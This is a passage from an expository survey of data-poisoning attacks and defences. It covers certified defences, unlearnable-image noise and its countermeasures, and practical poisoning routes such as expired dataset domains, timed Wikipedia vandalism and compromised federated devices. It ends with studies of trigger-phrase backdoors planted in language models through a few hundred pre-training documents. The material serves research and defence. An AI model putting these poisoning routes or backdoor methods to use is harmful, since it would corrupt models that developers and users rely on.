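With 2.9% poison, SEVER's error stayed below about 7% on 42 of 48 attacks. The other six did much more damage, raising the error to as much as 13.5%, because SEVER missed some of their poison at first. These examples lay beyond the SVM's margin on the correct side, where the gradient is zero. Once SEVER had removed the obvious poison and retrained the model, the missed examples were on the wrong side of the boundary and got high scores. Using three rounds of removal instead of two brought the error on all six attacks down to 7.4% or less.

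SEVER also worked better than the other defences on a ridge regression that predicts the activity of drug compounds from 410 features. The attacker used the principle of gradient cancelling to steer training towards a model that predicts zero for every compound. When the attacker added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, SEVER's MSE was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 without poison. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they mainly removed clean records.

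These experiments helped the developer by basing the number of examples SEVER removed on the true amount of poison, which a real developer would have to guess, as with TRIM. Diakonikolas and colleagues also tuned the regularisation on clean data. On Enron, SEVER removes the same share of each class, and that share must be large enough to catch all the poison even if the attacker puts it all in the smaller class. By their formula, it therefore deletes about 10% of the data to deal with 3% poison.

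### Random flips as protection against chosen ones

A filter or a method such as SEVER may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. A certified defence avoids this with a proof that a prediction can't change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples.

Randomised smoothing began as a certified defence against small changes to a model's inputs. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) applies it to training labels. The developer makes many copies of the training set, flips labels at random in each and trains a classifier on each copy. The classifiers vote on each new input. The larger the winning label's lead, the more label flips by an attacker the prediction can withstand.

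This works because the random flips partly hide the attacker's. Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with probability q. If the attacker changes one label, the probability of any particular set of noisy labels changes by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q, which is 1.5 when q = 40%.

Now suppose that 99% of the noisy training sets lead to the prediction "spam" and 1% lead to "legitimate". After r malicious flips, the share that leads to "legitimate" is at most

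1% × 1.5ʳ

This is 38% for nine flips and 58% for ten, so "spam" is certain to keep its majority after nine flips. A finer calculation, which uses the average change in probability instead of the largest, raises the certified number of flips to 19.

More noise gives more protection. If q were 10%, the factor would be 9, and the simple argument would certify the same vote against only one flip. But training on labels that are wrong 40% of the time lowers each classifier's accuracy and makes a 99% vote harder to achieve. In practice the developer trains a limited number of classifiers, so the estimated vote share is reliable only with high probability. Rosenfeld notes that other kinds of noise give certificates against other kinds of poisoning.

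### Voting by models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits each poisoned example's influence more directly. It divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change only one model.

Suppose 50 models vote 36 to 14 for "spam". If the attacker changes one vote from "spam" to "legitimate", the lead shrinks by two, from 22 to 20. After 11 changed votes the result is 25 to 25, and if ties go to the original leader, the prediction is still "spam". A twelfth changed vote would reverse it. If each altered example can change one vote, the prediction therefore survives

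22 / 2 = 11 alterations

The details of the method can lower this number. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a DPA rule that resolves ties in favour of the class with the smaller index. If that is the rival class, the prediction withstands only ten changed votes. DPA also assigns examples to parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a part number from the features and the label. Altering an example may therefore move it to another part, which changes two models. Five such alterations would leave a vote of 26 to 24, and a sixth could reverse it. The certificate of 11 still holds for added examples.

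Eleven alterations are 0.022% of a training set of 50,000 examples. The attack experiments typically poisoned at least 1% of the data, which in a set of this size is at least 500 examples, or about ten in each of the 50 parts. Even a unanimous vote would be certified only up to 25 alterations, or 0.05% of the data.

The certificate is a guaranteed minimum, however, and the true resistance may be much higher. The proof assumes that a single poisoned example can make the model trained on it give any answer the attacker wants, but a model also trained on 999 honest examples would usually resist. The proof also covers each prediction separately. To lower overall accuracy, the attacker has to change many predictions with the same few examples, and the examples that would change one prediction may not change another.

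Researchers report the strength of such defences as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly despite any attack of a given size. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images, or 0.8% of the 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder to learn, they certified half of the test images against only nine added images, or 0.018% of the 50,000 training images.

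Clean accuracy falls because each model learns from so little data. To certify a prediction against 500 added images, DPA needs a lead of at least 1,000 votes and therefore at least 1,000 models, each trained on an average of 60 MNIST images. That may be enough for simple digits, but a network can't learn to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs well from a few dozen examples. The developer has to split the data into fewer parts, which lowers the maximum number of added images a prediction can be certified against.

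Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA is a variant for attackers who can only flip labels. It trains each model on all the images without labels and on the labels from only one part of the data, so a flipped label still affects only one model.

### Getting more from the same vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificate by reusing each example in several models. The method divides the data into smaller parts and trains each model on several of them, so the training sets overlap. A poisoned example then affects a fixed group of models instead of one, but more models vote. The certificate improves because some models in each group may already vote against the leading class, and the attacker gains nothing from corrupting those. DPA's proof, by contrast, must assume that every poisoned example reaches a model that votes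 for the leading class.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists two related methods. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data and gives a statistical guarantee. Hash Bagging is designed to improve the certificate for a whole set of predictions, which is more relevant to availability poisoning. Gupta and colleagues also partition the data to calculate their lower bound for linear classifiers.

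The voting itself may have little room for improvement. According to the lethal dose conjecture, if even the best learner needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. For 50,000 examples and n = 1,000, that is about 50. DPA with the best learner comes within a constant factor of this limit, as does Finite Aggregation. If the conjecture is correct, the way to get larger certificates is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

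None of these certificates help when the attacker makes small changes to every training image, because every part of the data is then poisoned. Developers use adversarial training against that kind of attack.

### Certificates for ordinary training, 2025 and 2026

Voting and smoothing require training many models, but some recent work analyses a single training run instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks all the parameter values that poisoning could lead to. It covers attackers who can change examples by a limited amount and attackers who can insert any data they like.

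In a simplified example, a developer trains a model with one parameter on 100 examples, using a step size of 0.5 and limiting each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. An attacker who replaces one example can change the average gradient by at most 0.02, so the parameter after the first step is within 0.01 of its clean value. At the second step, the gradients of the unaltered examples also depend on where the parameter lies in that interval, so the calculation has to allow for every value in it. If every parameter value still possible after training gives the same prediction, that prediction is certified. The intervals tend to widen with each step, and after a long training run they may be too wide to certify anything. The same work suggests combining this approach with voting.

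Intervals can include parameter values that no real attack could produce, so a prediction may be safe without receiving a certificate. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to remove this uncertainty. It expresses the attack and the training run as one optimisation problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a solver finds the worst possible attack, the method certifies a prediction if and only if no permitted attack can change it. The paper claims to be the first general framework to do this for standard training procedures without modifying them. However, computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which was also a difficulty for the exact attacks on regression.

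Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, return to randomisation. Earlier certificates of this type each covered one kind of attacker, such as one who flips labels or one who inserts examples. Rose and Oprea's framework combines random samples of the training data with noise in the features, the labels and the test input. It uses f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are, to bound the effect of an attacker who faces several constraints at once, such as a maximum number of altered examples and a maximum change to each. The finer calculation for label flips above also relies on one of these measures. Rose and Oprea report the first certificates for bagging with added noise against attackers who can change features only by a limited distance. Their framework includes several earlier certificates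 as special cases.

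## Small changes to every training image, from 2019

Voting defences such as DPA offer no guarantee against the publisher of a dataset, who can poison all of it. The publisher alters every image, usually too slightly for people to notice, and keeps the labels correct. This is a clean-label attack with a poison rate of up to 100%. A model trained on the altered images fails on unaltered ones.

Someone could use the method for sabotage, for instance by giving away a dataset that ruins every model trained on it, but most of the research presents it as protection against unauthorised training. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, describe an organisation that releases data for academic research but doesn't want the recipients to build a working model. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, suggest that a social media company could alter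 its users' photos before displaying them. That would protect the users and the company's advantage over rivals who scrape its site. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, want individuals to alter their own photos before uploading them. Some artists alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade to harm image generators. Papers on protection often call the publisher the defender and the trainer the attacker.

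The usual limit on the changes is 8/255. Image files store the brightness of each colour in each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the publisher may change each number by at most 8. Some papers instead limit the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so an L2 norm of 1, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, allows a typical change of about 4.6 on the 0-to-255 scale.

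### Learned noise

Feng and colleagues train a generator network g to produce noise for each image. If f is the trainer's classifier, the publisher's problem is

maximise over g: the loss of f on clean images

subject to: f minimises the loss on the altered images x + g(x)

Feng and colleagues approximate the solution by training a classifier on the altered images and recording its parameters at every step. They then return to each recorded step, calculate how one update on the altered images would change the classifier, and adjust the generator so that the update does more harm on clean images. They repeat this 500 times, each time with a new classifier.

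With a limit of 0.032, or about 8/255, the accuracy of a small CNN on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.3% to 28.8%. On MNIST, where a limit of 0.3 allowed much more visible changes, it fell from 99.3% to 0.25%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The MNIST noise also ruined the accuracy of a random forest, the type of model that random label flips had hardly affected.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues look for noise that makes the training images easier to fit:

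minimise over δ and θ: the average of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), with no change in δ above 8/255

An example that a model already fits well has little effect on training, so if the noise alone brings the loss close to zero, the model learns little from the rest of the image. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Train a model on the altered images for a small number of steps.
2. Change each image in the direction that lowers the model's loss, and cut back any change above the limit.

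The procedure stops when the model makes almost no errors on the altered images. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored 19.9% on clean CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 94.8% without the noise. Huang and colleagues also made one noise pattern per class and added it to every image in that class, which lowered accuracy to 16.4%. However, anyone can recover a shared pattern by averaging the images of a class, and then subtract it.

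### Adversarial examples as poison

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a trained model misclassify it. Attackers normally use such inputs against finished models, but Fowl and colleagues put them in the training set. They train a model θ* on clean data, keep it fixed, and solve

maximise over δ: ℓ(θ*; x + δ, y)

Since θ* doesn't change, this is an ordinary one-level problem, solved with 250 gradient steps. With changes limited to 8/255, a new ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 6.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% when trained on clean images. In a variant, the publisher moves all images of one class towards the same wrong class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this variant lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%, while the basic version lowered it to 36.6%.

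Huang and colleagues had reported that noise of this type, made separately for each image, did not stop a network from learning. They used 20 gradient steps, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Accuracy below 10% means that the network has learned something systematically wrong. If the publisher alters a photo of a dog until a model classifies it as a cat, the photo contains faint features of a cat but still carries the label "dog". The new network learns to associate those features with the label "dog" and misclassifies real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found this pattern of errors. When they gave each altered image the label that the original model assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%.

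### Autoregressive noise

In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) make noise without a surrogate model or any other images. They calculate each value of the noise from its neighbours, using fixed rules that differ for each class, so that a simple filter can recognise the pattern.

In an invented one-dimensional example, the rule for dogs makes each noise value the average of the two before it. Starting from 4 and 0, the noise continues 2, 1, 1.5. Starting from 1 and 3, it continues 2, 2.5, 2.25. A filter that averages two neighbouring values and subtracts the next gives zero everywhere on both sequences, although they look unrelated. It generally doesn't give zero on noise made by another rule. CNNs use small filters like this one, so they can easily learn to tell the classes apart by their noise.

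The real version uses a 3 × 3 window, in which eight values determine the ninth, and scales the finished noise to an L2 norm of 1. These are the CIFAR-10 results of the four methods:

| Noise | Limit | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.032 per value | 77.3% | 28.8% |
| Error-minimising, separate for each image | 8/255 per value | 94.8% | 19.9% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 per value | 94.6% | 6.3% |
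| Autoregressive | L2 norm of 1 | 93.6% | 11.8% |

Which kind of noise lowers accuracy most depends on the limit placed on its size. Autoregressive noise did the most damage when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues held all the noise to an L2 norm of 1, while adversarial examples left an accuracy of 16.8% and error-minimising noise 26.9%. Autoregressive noise also worked best against a vision transformer, a type of network not built mainly from such filters, lowering the network's accuracy to 19.7%.

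### The shortcut explanation

These methods have different and even opposite objectives, yet they all work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for something the noise patterns have in common. They trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from the noise alone. It fitted 100% of the labels for learned and error-minimising noise, and 91.5% or more for adversarial noise. A linear classifier trained on the clean images fitted only 49.9%.

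The noise is therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but is absent when the model is used. Networks also learn shortcuts from natural data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them.

Noise this faint can dominate because it adds up over thousands of values. In an invented example, every image of a class contains the same pattern, which raises or lowers each of the image's 3,072 values by 6. A filter that matches the pattern adds up these changes and gets 18,432. If the image's own values vary independently with a standard deviation of 64, the filter's response to them has a standard deviation of only about 3,500. Real pixels aren't independent, but a network can still detect a faint pattern reliably.

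To test whether such a shortcut is enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without any attack algorithm. They chose a random point for each class, drew values around it, enlarged each value into an 8 × 8 patch and scaled the result down. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%.

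That experiment shows that linearly separable noise can be sufficient, but *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) showed that it isn't necessary. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of the labels from autoregressive noise, fewer than from clean images. The noise may still provide a non-linear shortcut, since a small convolutional network can separate it perfectly.

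The same study tested whether networks ignore the image entirely. The researchers took networks trained on altered data and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 70.0% for adversarial noise and 58.7% for autoregressive noise, compared with 36.0% for a network with random parameters, so both networks had learned useful features. In the autoregressive case, the best features came from early in training, before the network came to rely on the noise. For error-minimising noise, accuracy was only 39.6%, which fits the shortcut explanation well.

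*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raises a newer objection to the linear-shortcut explanation. Linear classifiers trained on altered images still score over 30% on clean CIFAR-10 images, while deep networks fall to about 10%. If linear shortcuts fully explained the damage, linear models should lose at least as much accuracy as deep networks. Zhu and colleagues instead propose an explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They measure it between a network's internal features for clean images and its features for the altered versions. Attacks that reduced this mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

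The correlation is not perfect, since autoregressive noise reduced mutual information more than adversarial noise did but left accuracy higher, at 17.4% compared with 11.2%. Low mutual information may also describe the failure more than explain it, because a network that relies on noise will respond differently when the noise is missing. The idea still led to a stronger attack, which makes the features within each class as similar as possible and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%.

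### When some of the images are clean

Most of the damage disappears if the trainer also has unaltered images. The noise doesn't help to classify those, so the network has to learn their content. Yu and colleagues compared training on the clean part of CIFAR-10 alone with training on all of it:

| Share altered | Clean images only | With error-minimising images | With adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
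| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% |

The attack has largely failed as sabotage at these shares, but it works better as protection because the altered images add little to what the trainer could learn without them. Images altered with autoregressive noise can even lower accuracy. With 5% clean data, accuracy fell from 75.0% on the clean images alone to 62.7% when the altered ones were added.

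Other experiments found more damage when most of the images were altered. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) tested six attacks and measured accuracies of 70% to 82% with 90% of the images altered, including 70.4% for error-minimising noise. With half of the images altered, accuracy was about 89% or 90% under all six attacks. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports a similar recovery in contrastive learning, where accuracy reached 70% to 77% with 5% clean data.

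Gradient cancelling works at much lower poison rates, but it can change the images visibly. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) proposes an attack for partly altered datasets. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that its noise slightly lowered accuracy even when only 10% to 30% of the data was altered.

The result is different if the publisher alters every image of some classes. When Yu and colleagues did this to one, three or five CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy fell below 3% on those classes and stayed above 93% on the others. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same pattern with a newer attack. This is closer to targeted poisoning than to availability poisoning, but it is what someone needs to protect only their own photos.

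### Adversarial training

The main countermeasure is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer changes each training image by up to a set radius to raise the model's loss, then updates the model on the changed images. A model trained this way can't rely on faint patterns, because the changes keep destroying them.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, give a theoretical reason for using it. If the publisher changed an image x into x′ by at most ε, then x also lies within ε of x′. The trainer doesn't know x, but its loss can't exceed the worst loss within that distance:

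ℓ(θ; x, y) ≤ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x′ + d, y)

Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, so it also pushes down the loss on the clean images.

In practice, adversarial training raised accuracy under Fowl and colleagues' attack to 83.0%. It worked less well against autoregressive noise at small radii, with 57.1% accuracy at a radius of 0.25. At a radius of 0.5, half the size of the noise, accuracy was 81.3%, as high as with adversarial training on clean data.

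Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training and makes the model less accurate on clean images. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop in accuracy from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A trainer who wants a model that classifies complex photographs well may therefore gain little from it.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise designed to survive adversarial training. The publisher chooses noise that minimises the training loss after the trainer has changed the images to raise it. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got models to learn from this data by adjusting the settings of adversarial training.

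### Compression, filters and purification

Processing the images before or during training takes less computation, but its success depends heavily on the type of noise. Huang and colleagues found that common augmentations, which randomly alter images during training, raised accuracy under error-minimising noise to 58.5% at best. Against adversarial noise, accuracy was only 11.9% with blurring and 15.9% with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Three augmentations, including Mixup, had no effect on autoregressive noise, because scaling the noise or cutting parts out of it preserves the rule relating neighbouring values.

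JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of the noise. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined its effect on images altered to stop a text-to-image model from learning a new concept. Strong compression replaced the chosen changes with something like random errors. Networks tolerate these well. Fowl and colleagues measured 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random noise of up to 8/255. However, according to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), more complex noise often survives image processing.

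A trainer can also use the shortcut to find the noise. The 2023 study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced orthogonal projection, which has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the altered images. It mostly picks up the noise, because the noise is easier to separate than the content.
2. Take the directions in its weights, one per class.
3. Remove each image's component along those directions, and train a network on what remains.

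With ten classes, this removes at most 10 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions, so most of the content remains. The method was often more effective than adversarial training and needed a fraction of the computation. According to *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), it works best when all the images in a class share one pattern, and less well on autoregressive noise.

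Purification uses a generative model to reconstruct the clean image. *BridgePure* (2024) trains such a model on pairs of images before and after protection. Anyone who can run their own photos through a public protection tool can produce as many pairs as they like. With 500 pairs, the method restored much of the data's usefulness, and with up to 4,000 it approached the original accuracy.

### Protection from a trainer who knows about it

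Protection works well against a trainer who has only altered images and trains a new network on them in the ordinary way, but it is unreliable against one who knows about the noise. Such a trainer can choose a countermeasure after seeing the data. Because the publisher can't change images that others have already copied, noise that resists every method known today may fail against one developed later.

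Zhu and colleagues claim that their 2026 attack beats earlier ones even under adversarial training, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* notes that purification is hard to use at scale because it needs elaborate models and extra data. Both mean more work for the trainer. But most noise is designed for networks trained from scratch, not for pretrained ones, which already have useful features. *When Priors Backfire* treats this as a weakness of existing methods and proposes noise to overcome it.

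In face recognition, the effect of altered photos depends on the task the model is trained for. Huang and colleagues altered the photos of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575. A network trained to name the person in a photo recognised those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else, and Fowl and colleagues' noise reduced the figure to 8%. But a system that decides whether two photos show the same person still worked well on the 50, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525 people. Its AUC fell close to random guessing, from 0.998 to 0.532, only when Huang and colleagues altered everyone's photos, which one person can't do.

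*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) calculates an upper limit on the clean accuracy of classifiers trained on altered data, which holds with a stated probability. The limit covers only classifiers whose parameters lie in a certain region. Adversarial training can lead to parameters outside that region, so the certificate doesn't guarantee protection against it. *DiffUE* (2026) reports that researchers have extended unlearnable examples to music and to videos used for tracking people.

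## Attackers' access to real training data, and the poisoning of large models, 2018 to 2026

Most of the experiments so far gave the attacker control of part of the training data from the start. In practice, an attacker first has to get poisoned data into the training set.

Attackers have tried to poison working systems, but published accounts of these attempts don't give the models' loss of accuracy, if any. The numbers come from researchers who poisoned their own models or calculated what an attacker could have done.

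### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's users can report an email as spam or as wrongly blocked, and Google's filter learns from the reports. Bursztein (2018), who worked on protection against abuse at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts to shift the filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

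This is label flipping through the feedback button. The spammers had reason to think it might work, since Nelson and colleagues had made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training mail. Bursztein doesn't say whether Gmail's accuracy changed, or what the spammers wanted beyond moving the boundary in their favour. The attempts count as availability poisoning only if the spammers meant the false reports to make the filter worse at recognising spam in general, not just their own.

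Bursztein's main advice is to limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users. If 500,000 honest users each report two emails and an attacker reports 200 emails from each of 1,000 accounts, the attacker supplies 200,000 of the 1.2 million reports, a poison rate of 17%. If the developer uses at most five reports per account, the attacker's share falls to 0.5%, and getting 200,000 reports through would take 40,000 accounts. Bursztein describes busy black markets for accounts, so a cap makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

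Services that collect malware from the public have a similar weakness. Bursztein mentions that an attacker could use poisoned data to get malicious programs classified as harmless, but he gives no example of this. He does describe false feedback from 2017, when users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in the app stores. That ranking may not have involved a trained model.

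### Expired domains in image datasets

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could be sure of getting poison into a large model's training data. They found that one way is to exploit the structure of image datasets. To avoid storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright, many of these datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the images from the listed sites.

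The sites can change after the list comes out. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer receives different content from what the dataset's maintainers saw. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

The researchers checked which domains had expired and what they would cost. The last two columns give shares of all the images in each dataset, and the figures for $1,000 are minimums:

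| Dataset | Year | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for no more than $60 a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even new ones have some. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

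To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their servers returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned none of the downloads.

They also searched two datasets for earlier attackers, looking for domains that had changed both owner and images. Conceptual Captions had one, which belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements, and LAION-400M had none. They knew of no real case in which anyone had poisoned a dataset of this size.

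They tested the possible harm with two integrity attacks on their own copy of LAION-400M. In the first, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. In the second, replacing the same number made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable in more than 90% of trials.

Availability poisoning would probably require far more images. The stronger attacks on neural networks lowered a model's accuracy by several percentage points when 2.9% of the training data was poisoned. That share of LAION-400M is about 12 million images, four times as many as its expired domains held in total. PubFig is small and old enough that expired domains held more than 2.9% of its images, but not all of those domains were for sale.

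### Wikipedia snapshots

Developers who train models on Wikipedia use snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that its operators make twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is online when a snapshot is made stays in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when most articles would be copied, because the process went through them in a fixed order at a steady speed. They also found that about 32% of reversed edits had been online for more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that a well-timed attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of the English articles. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

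The researchers calculated these shares without making any edits. They expected limits on the number of edits and bans on suspicious users to keep a real attacker below these shares. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a fix for each attack. To stop split-view poisoning, the maintainers of an image dataset can publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the datasets now come with hashes. However, the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as a new size. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, so requiring a match discards more than 60% of the images that remain.

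For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order or delaying the publication of each snapshot so that it can include editors' corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as much vandalism in a snapshot.

### Compromised devices in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model without handing over their data. Google uses it to predict the next word in its keyboard app, Gboard. Training repeats three steps:

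1. The server sends the current model to a sample of the devices.
2. Each device trains the model a little further on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, called an update.
3. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

An attacker who controls a device can poison the data on it, for instance by flipping labels. He can also ignore the data and send back whatever update he likes, which is called model poisoning.

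Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that earlier studies assumed far too many compromised devices. Some attacks needed up to 25%, which for an app with a billion installations means 250 million phones. They tested much smaller shares, with a server that simply averages the updates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters and Purchase contains shopping records:

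| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. This fairly describes their data poisoning results, where accuracy fell by at most two points. The conclusion is harder to accept for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points with one compromised device in 10,000. For an app with a billion installations, an attacker would still have to compromise 100,000 phones, but the ten-point loss occurred under plain averaging, which Shejwalkar and colleagues say was the only aggregation method that working applications used at the time.

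Model poisoning can do so much damage because averaging doesn't limit the influence of any one update. Suppose 100 devices take part in a round and each honest update has length 1. A malicious update of length 100 moves the average by 1, about as far as the other 99 could move it if they all pointed the same way. If the server first shrinks any update longer than 1 to length 1, the malicious update moves the average by only 0.01.

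This simple limit, called norm bounding, protected the models about as well as much more elaborate defences. With a defence in place and 1% of the devices compromised, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each device may contribute also worked well against data poisoning, for the same reason as a cap on Gmail reports.

Some of the elaborate defences did more harm than the attacks. With no attacker, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.6% under norm bounding but only 46.9% under Krum, which uses just one device's update per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested federated learning between small numbers of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and found data poisoning completely ineffective there, even with plain averaging.

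### Backdoors in language models

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Few outsiders can reach the post-training data, but anyone can publish a web page that may end up in the pre-training data.

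Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data persist after fine-tuning. They pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They considered this share realistic. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model whose training they copied, so an attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would control almost 0.3% of OLMo's data.

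One of their four attacks, called denial of service, taught the model to answer with gibberish whenever a chosen trigger phrase appeared. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a second language model assigns the text a low probability. A perplexity above 100 means, roughly, that the typical token had a probability below 1%. After post-training, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The attack still worked when only 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned.

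Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The attack is therefore a backdoor, despite its name, and ordinary performance tests do not detect it.

In another attack, which needed no trigger, Zhang and colleagues planted text that favoured one product over another or made a false comparison, such as calling the shorter of two rivers the longer. The models became more likely to give the planted answer to any user who asked. This is still targeted poisoning, because the errors concern only the chosen comparisons. The effect of an attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests didn't persist through post-training.

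A year later, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training data, as is usual, but the researchers used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents regardless of model size. They used a similar gibberish backdoor and counted it as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

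With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200, but with 100 it failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned already trained models on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

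The result does not show that 250 documents can lower a model's general performance. The number is probably constant because the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in honest text, so adding more honest text does not counteract the poison. An availability attacker, however, has to change the model's predictions for ordinary text, where honest documents do counteract the poison. In the payment reminder example, the attacker had to match the number of honest copies, so he would need more poison for a larger dataset.

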